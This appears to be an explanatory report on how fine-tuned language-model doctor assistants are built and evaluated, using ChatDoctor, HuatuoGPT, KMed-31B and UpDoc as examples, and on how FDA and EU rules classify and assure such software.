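# Safety and assurance of fine-tuned language-model doctor assistants in clinical consultation

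## What a fine-tuned doctor assistant is and how one is made

A doctor assistant is a language-model system that converses about a patient's health in or around a medical consultation. It may take a history, suggest diagnoses, advise the patient what to do next, or draft text for a clinician. It is built on a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A fine-tuned assistant uses an existing model that its developer has trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here medical texts or conversations between patients and doctors. Several strong current systems instead use a general model with careful instructions, so a result about one kind of system may not apply to the other.

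Assurance means evidence that justifies confidence in a stated use. The stated use matters as much as the evidence, because a claim like "this model is good at medicine" is too vague for any test to settle. A trial could support or refute a more specific claim, such as "this system can take a history from English-speaking adults who have already booked an appointment, and their doctor will read the transcript."

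### How many people already ask

The public has not waited for the assurance. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The detailed figures from Pew Research Center (2026), which ran the survey, put general chatbot use at 51% of adults, so about half of everyone who uses a chatbot has brought it a symptom. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over, which means that the people with the most illness use chatbots for health the least. Only 5% of health users call the information unhelpful. (That measures satisfaction. A user who received confident wrong advice and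 got better anyway would presumably also be satisfied.)

A March 2026 poll by KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found a very similar share: 32% of adults had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. Regular use also seems to be growing. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that 29% used AI this way at least monthly in another 2026 KFF poll, compared with 17% in an earlier KFF poll.

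Most of these people still see doctors. PBS reported survey findings that about eight in ten US adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, and that majorities of those using AI did so to prepare for an appointment or to make sense of one afterwards. But PBS also quotes an assistant principal in Alabama who regularly uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether an ailment justifies time off for a doctor's visit. This is triage, deciding how urgently a person needs care, and nobody with medical training sees the answer. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that a Florida man who had suffered a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment.

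### From a general model to a medical one

Developers first train a general model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. *Opportunities and Challenges for ChatGPT and Large Language Models* (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes the main ways of adapting such a model to medicine, and its list still covers most of the methods developers use.

The first is continued pretraining, in which the model gets more practice at next-word prediction, now on raw medical text. PMC-LLaMA, for instance, is Meta's LLaMA model trained further on 4.9 million journal articles. This helps the model use medical vocabulary and recall medical facts, but journal articles contain very few patients describing their symptoms in their own words, and a model trained only this way tends to continue a patient's message rather than reply to it.

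Instruction tuning supplies the replying. The developer collects pairs of a request $x$ and a good answer $y$, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make each answer more probable given its request. In symbols, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the next token of the answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before it. If the pairs are patients' questions and doctors' replies, the model gets credit for assigning high probability to the words the doctor wrote. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the doctor was right. Most of the peculiarities of early doctor assistants follow from this.

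Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, takes much less because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the model multiplies its input by a large matrix $W$, LoRA uses $W + BA$ instead, with $B$ tall and thin and $A$ short and wide. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an inner dimension of 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. Afterwards the developer can fold the product $BA$ into $W$, so that the finished model runs as fast as the original, or keep it as a separate file and swap it in and out. Anyone assessing such a system therefore has to consider that two hospitals can run the same base model with different small files attached and get different behaviour.

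Instruction tuning needs an example of a good answer to every request, while preference training needs only judgments of which answers are better. Usually, people compare several of the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to give answers with high predicted scores. Developers increasingly use another language model as the judge. If the judges, whether people or models, favour long, warm, decisive answers, the trained model will give more of them.

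Two other methods adapt a model without changing its weights. Prompting gives the model written instructions along with the patient's words. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model before it answers. Retrieval is useful in medicine because a hospital can replace an outdated guideline in the collection the same day, whereas correcting a fact learned in training requires training the model again. Clinicians can also check the answer against the retrieved passages. Retrieval fails when the search returns the wrong passage or when the model's answer does not follow the right one.

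### ChatDoctor, step by step

ChatDoctor's base model and the version of ChatGPT it was compared with both date from around the start of 2023, so its scores don't show how well current systems perform. It is still the clearest worked example because its developers published the data, code and weights.

In *ChatDoctor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) started with LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. They first trained it on 52,000 general instruction examples from Stanford University's Alpaca project to give it basic conversational ability. They then trained it on about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors from HealthCareMagic, an online consultation website. To prepare these exchanges, they filtered out very short conversations automatically, removed replies with errors by hand, erased details that identified patients or doctors, and ran a grammar checker over the rest.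 The medical training went through the data three times in batches of 192, for roughly 1,600 updates of the weights, and took three hours on six graphics processors. Each example was limited to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words for the question and answer together, which is too short for a long consultation.

Three hours is a strikingly short time. In 2023, a developer with a modest budget could already make a doctor assistant within a day, but getting evidence about how it behaves with patients takes far longer.

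The retrieval step uses a chain of prompts. The model first extracts keywords from the patient's question. A conventional search tool looks these up in Wikipedia or in a disease database that the team compiled from MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's site for patients. The software cuts the results into equal sections and ranks them by how many keywords each contains. The model then reads the top five sections in turn, picks out what seems relevant, and composes an answer from that. With retrieval, ChatDoctor could explain how to test for mpox and what the newly approved drug Daybue treats, while ChatGPT did not recognise either name. The training dialogues did not cover these topics, so the correct answers came from the retrieval and are not evidence that the fine-tuning worked.

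To evaluate the fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used questions from the roughly 10,000 conversations they had gathered from iCliniq, a second consultation site. They compared ChatDoctor's and ChatGPT's answers with the iCliniq doctors' answers using BERTScore, which uses another language model to match the words in two texts and measure how close the texts are in meaning. ChatDoctor's overall score (the F1, which combines precision and recall) was 0.8446 and ChatGPT's was 0.8406. The paper reports a p-value of about $10^{-111}$ for the difference, but the difference is only 0.004, while the scores of individual answers vary by about 0.014. With thousands of paired answers, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant.

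A worse problem is that the test measures how closely an answer resembles a doctor's reply on a consultation website, and ChatDoctor had been trained on 100,000 such replies. A model could score higher by learning the style of these replies without getting any better at medicine. Li and colleagues state that ChatDoctor is for academic research only, warn that it could give wrong answers in clinical use, and call for automated reference checking and human expert evaluation. For the time being, they thought it safer for such a model to assist physicians during face-to-face consultations.

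### What online consultations teach

In one of the paper's four sample dialogues, a patient who had felt a sharp pain near the spine during a shoulder press, and now had very sharp pain on breathing in and out, asked whether to go to urgent care. The iCliniq doctor suspected a muscle strain and suggested ibuprofen, but added that the patient should get immediate help if the pain was significantly disturbing their breathing. ChatGPT recommended urgent care. ChatDoctor attributed the pain to the muscles, described it as self-limiting, and recommended ibuprofen and warm compresses, but left out the doctor's warning about breathing. Li and colleagues present this as a success because ChatDoctor's answer was closer to the doctor's than ChatGPT's was.

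The pain may well have come from a strain, but a collapsed lung or a clot can also cause pain on breathing, and nobody had listened to this patient's chest. Doctors on consultation websites routinely answer without an examination, and they manage the risk by asking questions, giving warnings and offering to look again. In the reply about a white lump near the tonsil, the human doctor asks for an X-ray and tells the patient to "show me it later on". A model trained on thousands of such replies can learn to make the same offer, even though nobody is there to look at the X-ray. ChatDoctor's answer in that case ends by encouraging the patient to get in touch again. Its answer to a patient worried about a brain tumour begins by saying there is no need to worry and ends with "Best wishes, Chat Doctor".

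The dialogues also end before the patient's outcome is known. Li and colleagues describe in some detail how they cleaned the data, but mention no information on what happened to the patients. A reply that missed a dangerous illness can therefore have the same weight in the training set as a reply that caught one, provided both are fluent and neither contains an error that a reader could spot. Removing visible errors by hand helps, but the errors that matter most in triage often become visible only a week after the consultation.

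Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, explicitly aimed to make a model resemble a doctor. They complained that ChatGPT "does not perform as a doctor does" because it refused to diagnose or prescribe, and gave general advice where a doctor would have asked a question. The failure to ask questions was a problem of competence, but the refusals were a restriction that OpenAI had added for safety, and HuatuoGPT's designers trained it away. They trained a 7-billion-weight multilingual model on a mix of about 130,000 examples written by ChatGPT and about 96,000 derived from real doctors. The examples included both single answers and longer conversations.

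The most informative part of their paper is what happened when they trained on each source alone. With doctors' data only, the model asked clarifying questions, as they had hoped, but its replies were brief and poorly organised. Zhang and colleagues put this down to the doctors' lack of time. With ChatGPT's data only, the replies were detailed and tidy and avoided a diagnosis, so that the model resembled a "non-doctor friend". Simply mixing the two did not bring the questions back. For that the team needed preference training, in which a language model scored sample answers for informativeness, coherence and agreement with real doctors' diagnoses, among other things. The final reward was

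$$r = r_{RM} - 0.05\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r_{RM}$ is the reward model's score and the second term is a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour $\pi$ drifts from its starting point $\pi_0$. Only with this step did the finished system ask follow-up questions.

Zhang and colleagues' own example of good doctoring shows that a target like this can let errors through. A user reports a stomach ache. Over three rounds of questions, the doctor learns that the pain is in the lower abdomen, that it began the previous night with vomiting, and that the patient had eaten crayfish. The doctor then says acute gastroenteritis is highly likely and blames snail noodles, which the patient never mentioned. ChatDoctor's disease database also lists abdominal pain with vomiting under appendicitis. The exchange follows the pattern of a consultation, which is what the model was meant to learn.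 Physicians who compared single answers in 2023 preferred HuatuoGPT to ChatGPT in 52% of cases and to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best general model, in 10.5%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that generative systems were "not yet fully prepared for real-world deployment" in the biomedical domain.

### Medical models in 2026

Developers have kept building medically tuned models since GPT-4 came out. Current ones include Baichuan-M4 from China, the one-trillion-weight Cura 1T, Google's MedGemma family, and KMed-31B from NAVER, a South Korean internet company. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (KMed Team at NAVER, 2026) described that model in November. NAVER built it because hospitals are often not allowed to send patient data to outside systems, so they need a model small enough to run on their own machines.

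The training data have changed more than the basic methods. KMed-31B learned consultation from simulated patients. The team based the cases on 47 of the 48 common presentations and tasks in the clinical skills objectives of the Korean Medical Licensing Examination, leaving out breaking bad news. Software gave each simulated user a persona and a private record of facts. A lay user's first message might reveal everything relevant or almost nothing, so a good reply would often have to ask for more information. The team had another company's model, Kimi-K3, write 50,000 demonstration answers, instructing it to identify missing information and check whether the request rested on a mistaken premise. Two rounds of reinforcement learning followed, in which a language model graded answers against written criteria. The team also trained separate specialist models for examination questions and for diagnosis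 from case reports, then merged them all into a single model.

Simulated consultations keep the hurried replies of online doctors out of the training data. They also deliberately show the doctor asking questions before answering, a habit HuatuoGPT had to recover through preference training. The simulator fixes the diagnosis in advance, so the doctor's conclusion can be checked against it, but the data does not include outcomes, such as whether a patient got worse after going home. The demonstrations also carry the habits of the model that wrote them. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* states that its benchmarks do not show how the model would perform in patient care, where clinicians would have to review its output.

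Other developers release models that are further from a finished product. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion weights whose new abilities are mostly in reading scans, lab reports and health records. Golden and Mahvar (2026), in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, call Google's medical models "starting points for developers". According to The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis*, the licence requires approval as a medical device before anyone uses the weights for direct diagnosis or treatment. Whoever builds an assistant on such a model is responsible for showing that the assistant is safe.

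General models are now good enough that a developer can skip medical fine-tuning. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's research system for diagnostic conversation, in a Boston clinic. That version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro "without any domain-specific fine-tuning", and prompts guided it through five phases from intake to wrap-up. Google had trained an earlier AMIE on simulated consultations, so a result reported for AMIE could concern either kind of system. Benchmarks do not settle which approach is better, because KMed-31B scored higher than the general model Claude Opus 5 on one set of health conversations and ten points lower on another.

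A model labelled "general" may also have had substantial medical input. ChatGPT is a general model, but OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a network of more than 260 physicians whose feedback shapes ChatGPT's health answers. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of its behaviour comes from that feedback.

### Places in a consultation

An assistant can handle intake before the doctor sees the patient, asking about symptoms and history and giving the doctor a summary. In the Boston study, patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointment, and the doctor received both the summary and the transcript. An omission can mislead the doctor, who may reasonably assume the history is complete, but a competent doctor can still ask the patient again.

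ChatDoctor and HuatuoGPT imitated the advice role, which also covers most public use. Advice is patient-facing, meaning that the assistant's messages reach the patient without a clinician approving each one first. If the assistant wrongly tells a patient that the pain will pass, there may be no appointment at which someone could catch the mistake.

During follow-up after a diagnosis, the assistant explains results, reminds the patient about medication or asks whether a symptom has improved. Baichuan-M4's developers have worked towards this with a system that keeps a memory of each patient across conversations. A mistake stored in that memory can affect advice given months later.

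An assistant can also draft text for a doctor, such as a reply to a patient's message, a note, or a list of diagnoses to consider. The doctor is supposed to read the draft and can change it before it affects anyone. The 2023 ChatDoctor paper described a similar arrangement as more secure. This safeguard depends on the doctor actually reading each draft, and it is weaker when the doctor has forty to approve before lunch. Assurance for this role therefore has to include evidence about the doctor as well as the model.

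## Stating the intended use and finding which rules apply

Regulators classify software mainly by its intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the software does, for whom and in what setting. They therefore treat an assistant that takes a history for a doctor as a different product from one that advises a patient at home, even if the software is the same. Anyone deciding whether an assistant may talk to patients needs this statement in writing before looking at test scores, because it determines which rules apply and what the tests have to show.

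### Writing the statement

A usable statement names the patients, the setting, the person who reads the output and what that person will do with it. It also names the uses the maker excludes. For an intake assistant like AMIE in the Boston study, it might read:

> The assistant collects a history by text chat from English-speaking adults who have booked a routine appointment at a primary-care clinic. It gives the clinician a summary and the full transcript before the appointment. It is not for emergencies or for patients under 18.

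If the maker replaces the middle sentence with "It tells the patient whether to go to hospital," the model and all its questions can stay the same. But the reader is now a patient, the output is a recommendation, and a wrong answer can lead someone who needs an ambulance to stay home. In the United States, the maker has a good argument that the original version is not a medical device, but the changed version is one.

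A product whose stated intended use is "It gives the clinician a list of possible diagnoses, with the reasons for each" may qualify for an exemption if it meets the conditions described below.

The intended-use statement must also match what the software does, which is harder to ensure with a language model than with a questionnaire. A patient halfway through intake may type "my arm has gone numb, should I worry?" If the model answers, it is giving advice, even if the statement says it doesn't. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, recommends that companies consider realistic outputs and user interactions as well as their own product claims.

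Refusing to answer doesn't fully solve this. If a patient reports crushing chest pain, an intake assistant that keeps asking about allergies is dangerous, but one that tells the patient to call an ambulance has given medical direction. It makes sense to write the exception into the intended-use statement (for example, a fixed emergency message for a listed set of symptoms) and assess it as a separate function. US rules allow this because one product can contain both device and non-device functions.

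### When software is a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority over software only if it meets the legal definition of a device, which broadly covers products intended to diagnose, treat, prevent, cure or mitigate disease. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress removed several kinds of software from that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016: software for hospital administration, for healthy living unrelated to disease, for electronic patient records, and for storing or displaying certain data. Congress also removed some clinical decision support software, which helps with medical decisions.

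The FDA explains that last exemption in its guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The full text, which a regulatory consultancy has transcribed as Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), gives four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
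2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

An assistant that advises patients counts as a device because its recommendations don't go to a professional. The FDA says that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". One of its examples is software that calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a person with diabetes.

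The requirement for independent review explains why Congress restricted the exemption to software for clinicians, who are trained to catch its mistakes. A doctor who reads "consider pulmonary embolism, because of the recent flight and the swollen calf" can check both facts and knows what else causes a swollen calf. Most patients don't know the other causes. Even for clinicians, the exemption doesn't cover urgent decisions, because the FDA thinks people under time pressure are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions. An alert that warns a doctor of a possible stroke is therefore a device.

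Not every device goes through FDA review. The agency sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and it has said it does not intend to enforce the requirements at all for some low-risk software. This matters for the sentence about going to hospital, because the examples of such software in the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications*, last revised in 2022, include software that takes users through a questionnaire of signs and symptoms and recommends a suitable type of health care facility.

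So a maker of a triage chatbot could accept that its product is a device and still argue that the FDA has chosen not to enforce its device rules against it. This argument is weaker for a language model than for the questionnaires the FDA had in mind, because a questionnaire has a finite number of paths that someone can check. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), another legal analysis, advises companies that have relied on non-enforcement to reconsider, particularly for patient-facing products, including those they describe as educational. A hospital offered such a product should ask whether the maker considers it not a device, a device the FDA doesn't pursue, or an authorised device, because the FDA has reviewed the product only in the last case.

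### What changed in January 2026

The FDA reissued its decision-support guidance on 6 January 2026, and again with a small correction on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a clinician one answer instead of several. The FDA still considers that such software fails the condition on recommendations, because a single specific diagnosis or treatment directs the clinician's judgment. But it no longer intends to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

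An assistant that drafts for a doctor can therefore offer one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, provided the doctor reviews and finalises it. The allowance is narrow. In the FDA's examples, software may recommend one care pathway for chronic low back pain, but the same software for acute back pain after an accident remains under FDA oversight. Software may also predict a patient's risk of future heart trouble, but not the risk within the next 24 hours.

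Lawyers disagreed about how much the revision had changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concluded that it keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) saw a significant shift, but its assessment also covered a looser policy on wellness products, which the FDA issued the same day as the revision, and the FDA's withdrawal on 7 January of its guidance on clinical evaluation of medical software. According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the wellness policy reduces oversight of some products that measure things like blood glucose.

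For advice to patients, Covington's reading fits better. The FDA kept its position that software giving such advice is a device, and referred makers to its existing policies for the details. One of the policies it lists, even in the version of 29 January, is the clinical evaluation guidance it had withdrawn three weeks earlier, so makers cannot rely on that reference to find out how much clinical evidence a patient-facing assistant needs.

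### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is about generative AI, which produces new text or images and so includes every doctor assistant in this report. On its page for the paper, the FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and does not set out what evidence the agency expects in applications. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The public had until 19 October to answer the paper's 26 questions.

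A product can't comply with the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled devices, and a salesperson who claims that it does is mistaken. Binding or even advisory rules may also be far off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, policy emerged from individual decisions. Still, the generative AI paper is the best available indication of how FDA reviewers think about these systems, and its risk grid is useful to anyone writing an intended-use statement.

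The grid has two axes. The horizontal axis shows how independently the function acts: it gives information without directing anyone, gives information that directs an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts entirely by itself. The vertical axis shows how bad the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. Crowell & Moring and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describe three of the FDA's examples, which fall roughly as follows on the grid.

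| Function | How independently it acts | If the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone cream to a patient with a poison ivy rash | Directs an action | Limited: the rash itches for longer |
| Tells a patient with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department | Directs an action | Severe: a heart attack goes untreated |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat with no clinician involved | Acts by itself | Less severe than wrongly starting clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke |

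The chest-pain function sits high on the grid because of the harm its words could cause if they are wrong, even though it only produces words. The antibiotic function sits far to the right, but the FDA still regards it as less risky than software that starts stroke treatment with similar independence. An intake summary would go on the left because it provides information without directing anyone, although a summary that omits a patient's blood thinner could do serious harm.

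Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison is helpful, but it hides something. The expected harm from an answer is roughly

$$P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{wrong}) \times \text{severity}.$$

Independence mostly affects the middle term. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong answer one time in 100 and a supervising clinician catches nine in ten of these errors. One answer in 1,000 is then wrong and reaches the patient uncorrected. Without the clinician, up to one in 100 does. Neither axis of the grid measures how often the assistant is wrong. The grid can therefore suggest how much evidence a function needs, but a low position on it is not evidence that the function works.

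The FDA also discusses circumstances that could change a function's position on the grid. Patients may be less able than clinicians to spot an error, and general practitioners less able than specialists, so the risk of the same output can depend on who reads it. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, adds the example of measurements, which don't include instructions but which users often can't check for accuracy. For advice on seeking care, the FDA is considering the harm from sending people to care unnecessarily as well as from failing to send them when they need it. Sending everyone to the emergency department causes unnecessary care and anxiety, and patients may stop trusting the advice.

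### Why "talk to your doctor" changes little

Makers often add a sentence telling the patient to consult a doctor, partly in the hope that the answer will count as information. According to Hall Render, the FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. The more specific, personal and action-oriented an output is, the more directive it is, even if it avoids words like "should" and "recommend". A disclaimer "may not" make such an output less directive. The reasoning is sound, though the wording is tentative, as it is throughout the paper.

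Adding "talk to your doctor" to ChatDoctor's reassuring reply to the patient with pain on breathing, for example, would not have changed the diagnosis, the treatment or the implied permission to stay at home. The patient has to decide that night whether to seek care, and the doctor may not be available for days. A disclaimer that appears under every answer also doesn't help the patient tell the dangerous answers from the harmless ones.

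A specific instruction such as "See a doctor today, before you take anything" changes what the patient does and may make the answer safer. It doesn't make the answer less directive, because it tells this patient to do a particular thing by a particular time.

The same problem is harder to see in long conversations. A patient might ask what causes chest pain and receive a general list. Five messages later, after the patient has mentioned their age, their gym session and where it hurts, the assistant is discussing that patient's own pain. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has raised this gradual drift as a question for its framework. A maker who calls a function "informational" on the basis of single questions and answers has not tested whether it stays informational over a long conversation,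 which is harder.

Covington observes that the FDA's grid does not determine whether a function is a device, which of the three device classes it belongs to, or what evidence each region of the grid requires. The FDA separately outlines the evidence it would expect, with ten elements of benchmark testing followed by clinical confirmation and later monitoring, all in proportion to risk. It would apply these to the finished product as patients encounter it, and good scores for the underlying foundation model would not be enough.

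### UpDoc, from the FDA's own record

UpDoc, an insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is the closest thing to a patient-facing language-model assistant with FDA clearance. The FDA cleared it (K253281) on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. The clearance came through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The earlier device was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator that patients type their glucose readings into.

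UpDoc has a narrow intended use. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, it gives patients insulin instructions "based on a healthcare provider-specified treatment plan". It requires a prescription, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it. The clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, chatting or speaking. A cloud program applies the clinician's rule and returns the next dose.

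The dosing is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, each adjustment is limited to 20% in either direction, so a patient on 30 units could go up or down by at most 6 units at a time. The dose can increase every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. It can decrease daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

The handling of symptoms is the most instructive part of the design. In the company's summary, which accompanies the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), UpDoc does not interpret or diagnose symptoms. If a patient reports one that the clinician's protocol covers, the protocol determines whether to change the dose or lock the system. If a patient reports any other symptom, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. A general doctor assistant, faced with a symptom nobody had planned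 for, would normally discuss it. UpDoc gives up that ability, and in exchange its makers can list in advance everything it may do. (It will presumably also send some people to a doctor for a stubbed toe.)

The FDA wrote "Not applicable" under "Clinical Studies" in its summary, and the company wrote that "No clinical testing was performed." The company's application relied instead on software and cybersecurity testing and on usability studies, in which patients with varying experience of technology and clinicians who manage diabetes carried out the critical tasks. The FDA concluded that both groups could use the app without errors that would compromise safety. Its public summary does not give the number of participants, the tasks or the error rates.

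There is a reasonable case that this is enough for the calculation, because the prescribing clinician defines the rule, engineers can verify the arithmetic exhaustively, and a similar calculator was already in use. The case is weaker for the conversation, the feature that distinguishes UpDoc from d-Nav. If a patient says "one-eighteen" and the software records 180, even a deterministic program will calculate the wrong dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) says the main question for the language model is whether it will "extract and route the right facts". The 20% cap would limit the effect of one such mistake, but a mistake that recurs with a particular accent could repeatedly push the dose in the wrong direction.

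Innolitics also traces UpDoc's origins to a randomised trial at Stanford University in 2021 and 2022, which studied a voice-based assistant for managing basal insulin. The trial is relevant background, but it ended before the company publicly described using language models, and the FDA's record of the clearance doesn't rely on it.

### The changes the FDA approved in advance

The clearance included a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes the maker can make without a new application, along with their tests. The FDA's summary mentions six categories of change but lists five. The company's summary also has five: default settings and clinical definitions, newly supported insulins, additional dosing features, the user interface, and new ways of entering data.

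Every change must pass all its automated tests, keep the dosing deterministic, and leave the core clinical decisions unchanged. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. These strict conditions suit software that has a correct answer for each input.

The plan counts support for Spanish or Mandarin as an interface enhancement. That is fair for buttons and printed instructions, but in a spoken conversation a new language could change how often the system mishears a number, and a hospital should want that measured separately. Neither list mentions replacing or updating a language model. If the conversation does depend on one from an outside supplier, the plan omits the most likely change, and the company would have to decide under its ordinary change procedures whether the change needs a new clearance.

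### Has the FDA authorised a generative AI device?

In June 2026 UpDoc announced that it had the first FDA-cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, links that announcement to the December 2025 clearance. Another law firm, Steptoe, says that a language model handles the conversation and a locked algorithm handles the dosing. But the FDA's decision summary, the clearance letter and the company summary do not mention language models. They describe a "Conversation Service" without specifying what it runs on.

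Government statements suggest otherwise. The Congressional Research Service wrote on 10 June, almost six months after the clearance but before UpDoc's announcement, that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. A later statement is harder to explain. After the August discussion paper, the trade publication MedTech Dive cited a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department as saying that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. The same article quotes UpDoc's chief executive praising the discussion paper.

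Both statements can be true if they describe different things. The FDA authorises a device for what its application describes, and this application described a drug-dose calculator with voice and chat entry, so an official searching the records for generative AI devices would not find it. The company is describing the technology inside its product. Innolitics cites 2024 press reports that UpDoc used several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Alternatively, the June announcement may have covered functions beyond the version the FDA cleared. Innolitics was unsure at first whether the announced and cleared devices were the same, but by August it was treating the clearance as an example of a language-model device.

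The public record doesn't settle which explanation is right. It also doesn't show that the FDA tested a language model talking to patients, so the common inference that the FDA examined one and found it safe is unsupported. A hospital considering UpDoc should ask which model the product uses, whether the FDA's reviewers knew about the model, and how often the product records a wrong number.

It should also compare the marketing with the clearance. UpDoc's press release, *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Clinical AI Platform*, published by Cathay Innovation, one of its investors, describes a platform for care that would historically have required an encounter with a physician or other licensed provider. But the clearance covers insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes. If the company offered a blood pressure assistant, the existing clearance would not cover it.

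Other generative products have reached patients or come closer to authorisation without obtaining it. In March 2026 the FDA gave a patient-facing application from the company RecovryAI a breakthrough designation, which offers closer contact with the agency during development but not permission to sell. The FDA's TEMPO pilot exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data, and one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice. MedTech Dive reports that consumer chatbots are outside the FDA's purview altogether. This is somewhat perverse, because a company that states a precise medical use takes on the full set of obligations, while a general chatbot can answer the same patient's question without its maker taking on any of them.

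### The European Union

When the FDA announced its paper, Michelle Tarver, the agency's device director, said she hoped the resulting approach could be a model for regulators around the world. The European Union already has binding rules, and they divide products differently.

Whether software falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 depends on its "intended purpose", which includes what the maker claims in advertising as well as on the label. The Regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that advises clinicians. Software that lists possible diagnoses for the doctor is therefore a medical device, as is software that advises patients about going to hospital. An intake assistant that only records answers and passes them on is probably not a device, but one that summarises the answers and picks out what is clinically important is harder to classify.

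The class depends on the decision the software informs. Under the Regulation's Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A literal reading puts advice on chest pain in class III. Under European guidance, how far the software drives the decision also matters, so a maker has some room to argue for class IIb.

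The maker of a device in class IIa or higher needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. The notified body examines the quality system and the technical file, including a clinical evaluation. The Regulation also requires a clinical investigation for class III devices, with limited exceptions, so the maker of one would find it difficult to answer "not applicable".

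Some older symptom checkers remain on sale under earlier, looser rules. A product can stay on the market until 31 December 2028 if its maker declared it class I before 26 May 2021, met later application deadlines, and doesn't significantly change its design or purpose. Replacing a decision tree with a language model would almost certainly be a significant change.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI medical devices, which it treats as high-risk if they need assessment by a notified body. It requires risk management, control of training data, record-keeping, human oversight, and evidence of accuracy and robustness. The 2026 amendments known as the digital omnibus postponed these duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act separately lists systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk, and the date for listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.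 The duty to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system took effect on 2 August 2026.

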